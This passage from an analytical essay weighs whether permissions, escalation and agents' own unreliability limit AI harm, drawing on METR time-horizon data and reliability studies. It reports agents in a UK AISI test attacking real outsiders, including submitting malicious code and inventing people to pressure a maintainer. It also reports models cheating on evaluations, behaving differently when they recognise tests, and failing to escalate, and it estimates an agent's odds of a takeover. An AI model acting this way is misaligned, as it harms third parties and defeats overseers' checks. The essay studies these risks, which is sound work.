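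**Staged release** means applying a change to a small part of a system first, or holding it back until someone has reviewed it. Knight copied its new code to a few servers at a time over several days, but customers' orders didn't use the code until August 1, so the firm had no chance to see the fault on a small scale.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tests a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent inspect and undo its own steps. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate stayed at 99% and users had to respond to fewer prompts. These results are promising, but the researchers designed both the file system and the test. The final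 review also depends on a person, and the system doesn't cover requests to outside services, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

**Trading halts** stop a whole market for a set time. US exchanges normally pause trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, with further limits at 13% and 20%. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an automatic five-second pause in the main stock index future was enough for its price to stabilise and begin to recover, although many individual shares kept falling. Halts can also backfire. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it the same week, after it had closed the market early on two days. The regulator concluded that traders had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling.

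A market-wide halt might not stop a failure like Knight's, because the halt depends on the overall index, and Knight was buying some shares while selling others.

### Permissions compared with escalation

Suppose two companies each run an agent that attempts 20 wrong deletions a year, and each deletion would destroy all the data the agent's token can reach. At the first company, the token reaches $1 million of data, but escalation to a person stops 99% of the deletions. The second company has no escalation, but its agent's token reaches only $20,000 of data. After each loss, the company restores the data by hand, at a cost equal to the data's value.

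| | Deletions that go through per year | Average yearly loss | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation only | 0.2 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Narrow token only | 20 | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Both | 0.2 | $4,000 | $20,000 |

Escalation does better on average here, but only the narrow token lowers the largest single loss. Using both is far better than using either alone. A company that used both could get something like the strong conclusion of the escalation argument, although the token would set the limit rather than the person.

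Another advantage of permissions is that engineers can test them in advance, by trying a forbidden deletion with the agent's own token and seeing whether it fails. They can't test in the same way whether an agent will recognise a situation nobody has imagined.

Records of real incidents seem to favour requiring a person's approval, but they are hard to interpret. Among cases in which a generative AI system acted, Kumar and colleagues find real harm in 8% of those involving assistants that need approval and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. However, the first group consists almost entirely of vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, which rarely involve actual harm, so Kumar and colleagues caution against attributing the gap to autonomy.

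A limit set by permissions can fail too, usually because someone configured it wrongly. Amazon's engineer had more access than expected, and PocketOS didn't know what its token could do. Narrow permissions also prevent useful work, so people want exceptions. To cap the loss, a company then needs a second, higher limit that no single approval can lift.

It is also difficult to know what an agent can reach. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found the token. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 42% of its cases of damage or demonstrated attacks, the harm extended beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. *M* therefore has to include everything the agent could do with any password it might find.

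## Would weakness in rare cases stop an AI agent from causing a catastrophe?

According to the incompetence argument, an agent that still fails in unusual situations would fail at some point while attempting a harm that takes a lot of work, such as breaking into a defended organisation and keeping control while its staff try to win it back. The argument doesn't cover harms that need little skill, such as deleting a database with a single command.

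### Five hundred steps

Suppose a harmful plan has *s* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the plan. If mistakes are independent, the plan succeeds with probability *p*^*s*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right, which most users would consider very good, would complete a 500-step plan only about 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). The true figure could be lower, because such a plan puts the agent in situations it never met in training, and defenders will try to create more of them.

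This calculation's weak point is its assumption that every mistake is fatal. Programmers often make mistakes and still finish their programs. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 ends the plan, and the chance of success rises to 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

| Steps in the plan | Every mistake is fatal | Nine in ten mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
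| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 540 million | 14% |

Nobody knows what share of its mistakes an agent would repair in a plan like this. It can rerun a program that crashed, but it can't undo an alarm it has set off.

An agent can also try again. If each attempt has about a 0.7% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give it about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once, and agents are easy to copy. However, the attempts may not be independent, since identical copies tend to get stuck at the same obstacle. Failed attempts can also attract attention. If each failure carries a 10% chance that somebody shuts the agent down for good, its chance of ever succeeding is about 6%, however many times it plans to try.

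Success rates may also vary widely around the 99% average. Suppose 450 of the 500 steps are familiar, with a success rate of 99.9%, and 50 are unfamiliar, with a success rate of 91%. The plan then succeeds about 0.6% of the time. A detour of 1,000 familiar steps, though twice as long, would succeed 37% of the time. The agent can find this detour only if it knows which steps it is bad at. Escalation requires the same knowledge, so training a system to recognise its limits could also help it plan around them.

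People can also handle the cases an agent can't. An agent might pay a freelancer for a piece of work that looks harmless by itself, and the freelancer would have no reason to refuse. If someone is using the agent to do harm, they can help it knowingly and may be an expert. Some harms also take only a few steps, so a 1% error rate offers almost no protection against them.

### How reliable are agents over long tasks?

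METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures for several models from METR's data:

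| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 80% horizon is between a tenth and a fifth of the 50% horizon, so these agents were undependable even on tasks much shorter than the ones that were too hard for them. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and the 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

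To estimate success at other lengths, we need a model of how agents fail. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, which acts as the half-life. The formula repeats the 500-step calculation with minutes in place of steps. For Mythos Preview, it predicts a success rate of about 0.1% on a task that takes a human 174 hours, which is ten times the model's horizon.

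Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he finds that an agent's risk of failure per minute probably falls as it gets further into a task. The figures for Mythos Preview fit this better, because a half-life of 17.4 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours, and the measured one is 3.1. If we draw a standard curve with a declining failure rate (a Weibull curve) through the two measured horizons, the success rate on the 174-hour task is about 4%, more than 40 times as high as under the half-life model. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at under two minutes instead of 15. A curve through two uncertain points proves little, but it suggests that agents are less dependable on short tasks and more likely to succeed at very long ones than the half-life model implies, both of which are bad for safety.

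Cheating has made newer models harder to measure. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The last figure also matters to the argument that incompetence would prevent a catastrophe, because an agent can reach its goal by breaking the rules.

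Evidence from a simulated attack looks better for the argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The attack would take a human about 20 hours. If the model couldn't repair mistakes, that success rate would mean it got about 96% of steps right. At that rate, a 500-step plan would succeed about once in 150 million attempts. But no earlier model had completed the attack.

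### Unreliable for whom?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and least on the more open-ended assistant tasks.

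Their measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs on a task in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, while an agent that succeeds in four runs of five scores 0.36. All the models had low scores, including the newest.

Inconsistency hinders people who rely on an agent more than it prevents harm. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has only an 8% chance of succeeding in all of five independent runs, but a 99% chance of succeeding in at least one. A bank that uses the agent to process payments needs every run to succeed, while a thief may need only one success. Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety score out of their overall average because the average would hide rare severe failures. Such failures were less common in the newest models, but they still occurred.

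The Remote Labor Index tests longer and more varied work by giving agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still falls short on 58.7% of the projects, down from 97.5% 13 months earlier.

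AI models improve more slowly on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Even so, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

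These results are the best current support for the incompetence argument. A long campaign against opponents would require many judgements that no test can check, such as whether a target has become suspicious. But the results apply to long, open-ended plans and provide little evidence about short technical ones.

### A system that doesn't ask

The arguments for escalation so far assume that the system will send a person any hard case it recognises. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something its developers and users don't want, may recognise a hard case and carry on without asking. The theorems about asking for help don't cover this, because they assume that the agent follows the rule for when to ask. Escalation can also fail in cases of misuse, because the person who answers the agent's question may be the one who wants the harm, and will say yes.

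Failures in rare cases are hard to detect from averages. Suppose a system meets 1,000 hard cases, and its aims conflict with people's in ten of them. If it escalates 90% of the other 990 but none of those ten, its overall escalation rate is 89.1%. A company tracking the overall rate would see a drop of less than one percentage point from 90%, even though the ten missed cases were the most important to catch.

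In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of this kind. It was running a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the test. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

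The conditions were unusual because UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope, although similar behaviour also occurred when the agent had what it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5. That rate, about a fifth, is not a reliable guide to products with their safeguards on.

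The attack was stopped by the maintainer and by security monitoring that picked up unusual data leaving the system, not by a request from the agent. Both checks worked because they were outside the agent's control. The behaviour began on July 25, but the alert came on July 28. UK AISI then ended all the runs within an hour, so almost all of the response time passed before anyone noticed the problem. UK AISI concedes that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

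### What the replays found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation without internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

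After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer to the question, but it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

So the model could recognise the harm when asked, but that didn't stop it while it was working. It behaved like the agents in HiL-Bench that wrote that they were stuck and submitted their work anyway, except that here a stranger would have been harmed. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which training that rewards finished tasks favours convenient conclusions. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was real. They acknowledge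 that their evidence about the cause is indirect. Whatever the cause, such reasoning could also mislead a monitor that reads it, because the agent describes a harmful action as harmless.

The same team tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether they would attempt a similar attack on an outsider. The team also examined the reasons models gave for not carrying out the attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
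|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The models in the last two rows look equally safe, but they stopped for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't find a workable way to continue, which fits the incompetence argument. That protection would disappear with a more capable model or an easier target. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong or out of scope, and greater capability wouldn't remove that reason.

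The later Claude models may still look better than they are, because they recognised far more often that somebody was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra may instead look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might behave differently if it thought the target was real. In OpenAI's own test, reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Järviniemi and colleagues found more attempts by Astra than by Sol. Because the two tests rank these models in opposite orders, neither test's rates are a good guide to what will happen in use.

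### Will the weakness last?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the reliability study, expect AI to spread slowly through important work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations will want to see a system perform reliably in less critical roles before giving it consequential ones. If so, an agent that fails unpredictably would never get the access it needs to cause a catastrophe.

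This is probably right for power stations and operating theatres, where regulators and insurers have a say, but it is much less convincing for software. People often grant access because it is convenient, without waiting for proof. Many Claude Code users already skip permission prompts, and the agent in the UK AISI incident had an internet connection before anyone had shown that it would use the connection properly.

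A second reason for comfort is that capable models often fail in inconsistent ways. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues divide a model's errors into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which doesn't. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias. They found that variance made up a larger share of errors the longer models reasoned and acted, and that in several settings this share was also larger in bigger models than in smaller ones. If this holds, we should expect more failures that resemble industrial accidents and fewer that come from consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

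But a tendency towards incoherence doesn't rule out coherent failures. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 made the same error every time by continuing the attack. If an agent has many copies, one coherent failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Incoherent failures can also do harm, since an agent can destroy data without any lasting purpose.

Others expect the remaining gaps to close quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by early March, which made the forecast look much too conservative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human researchers.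 He relies on METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Outsiders can't easily check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In a 500-step task, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of success from 0.7% to 61%. Metavert puts the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 129 days. If the error rate halves each time the horizon doubles, as it would under the half-life model, a tenfold reduction takes about 14 months. An agent that is almost certain to fail at one yearly safety review could therefore be likely to succeed two reviews later. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue at such high reliability, and progress on judgement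 may be slower. Even so, a company that relied on an agent's incompetence would have to keep measuring it, and the measurements are getting worse.

### Harms that incompetence makes less likely

Incompetence reduces some risks. It makes an AI takeover less likely if the agent has to succeed at the first attempt, over months, against people who adapt to what it does. It also makes any plan less likely to succeed if the plan depends on many judgements nobody can check along the way. And it limits a person with no relevant skills who wants an agent to carry out an elaborate attack from start to finish, because that person can't repair its mistakes. It offers much less protection against an expert who can repair nine in ten of those mistakes and can make much more use of the agent's strengths.

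An agent's incompetence gives little protection against harms that take only a few steps, or that add up from many small successes by many copies. It also gives little protection when failed attempts have no consequences for the agent, but defenders can change this by detecting failures and shutting the agent down. In the earlier calculation, the agent's chance of ever completing the 500-step plan was about 6% if each failure carried a 10% risk of permanent shutdown. If defenders missed so many failures that this risk was only 1%, the agent's chance would be about 40%.
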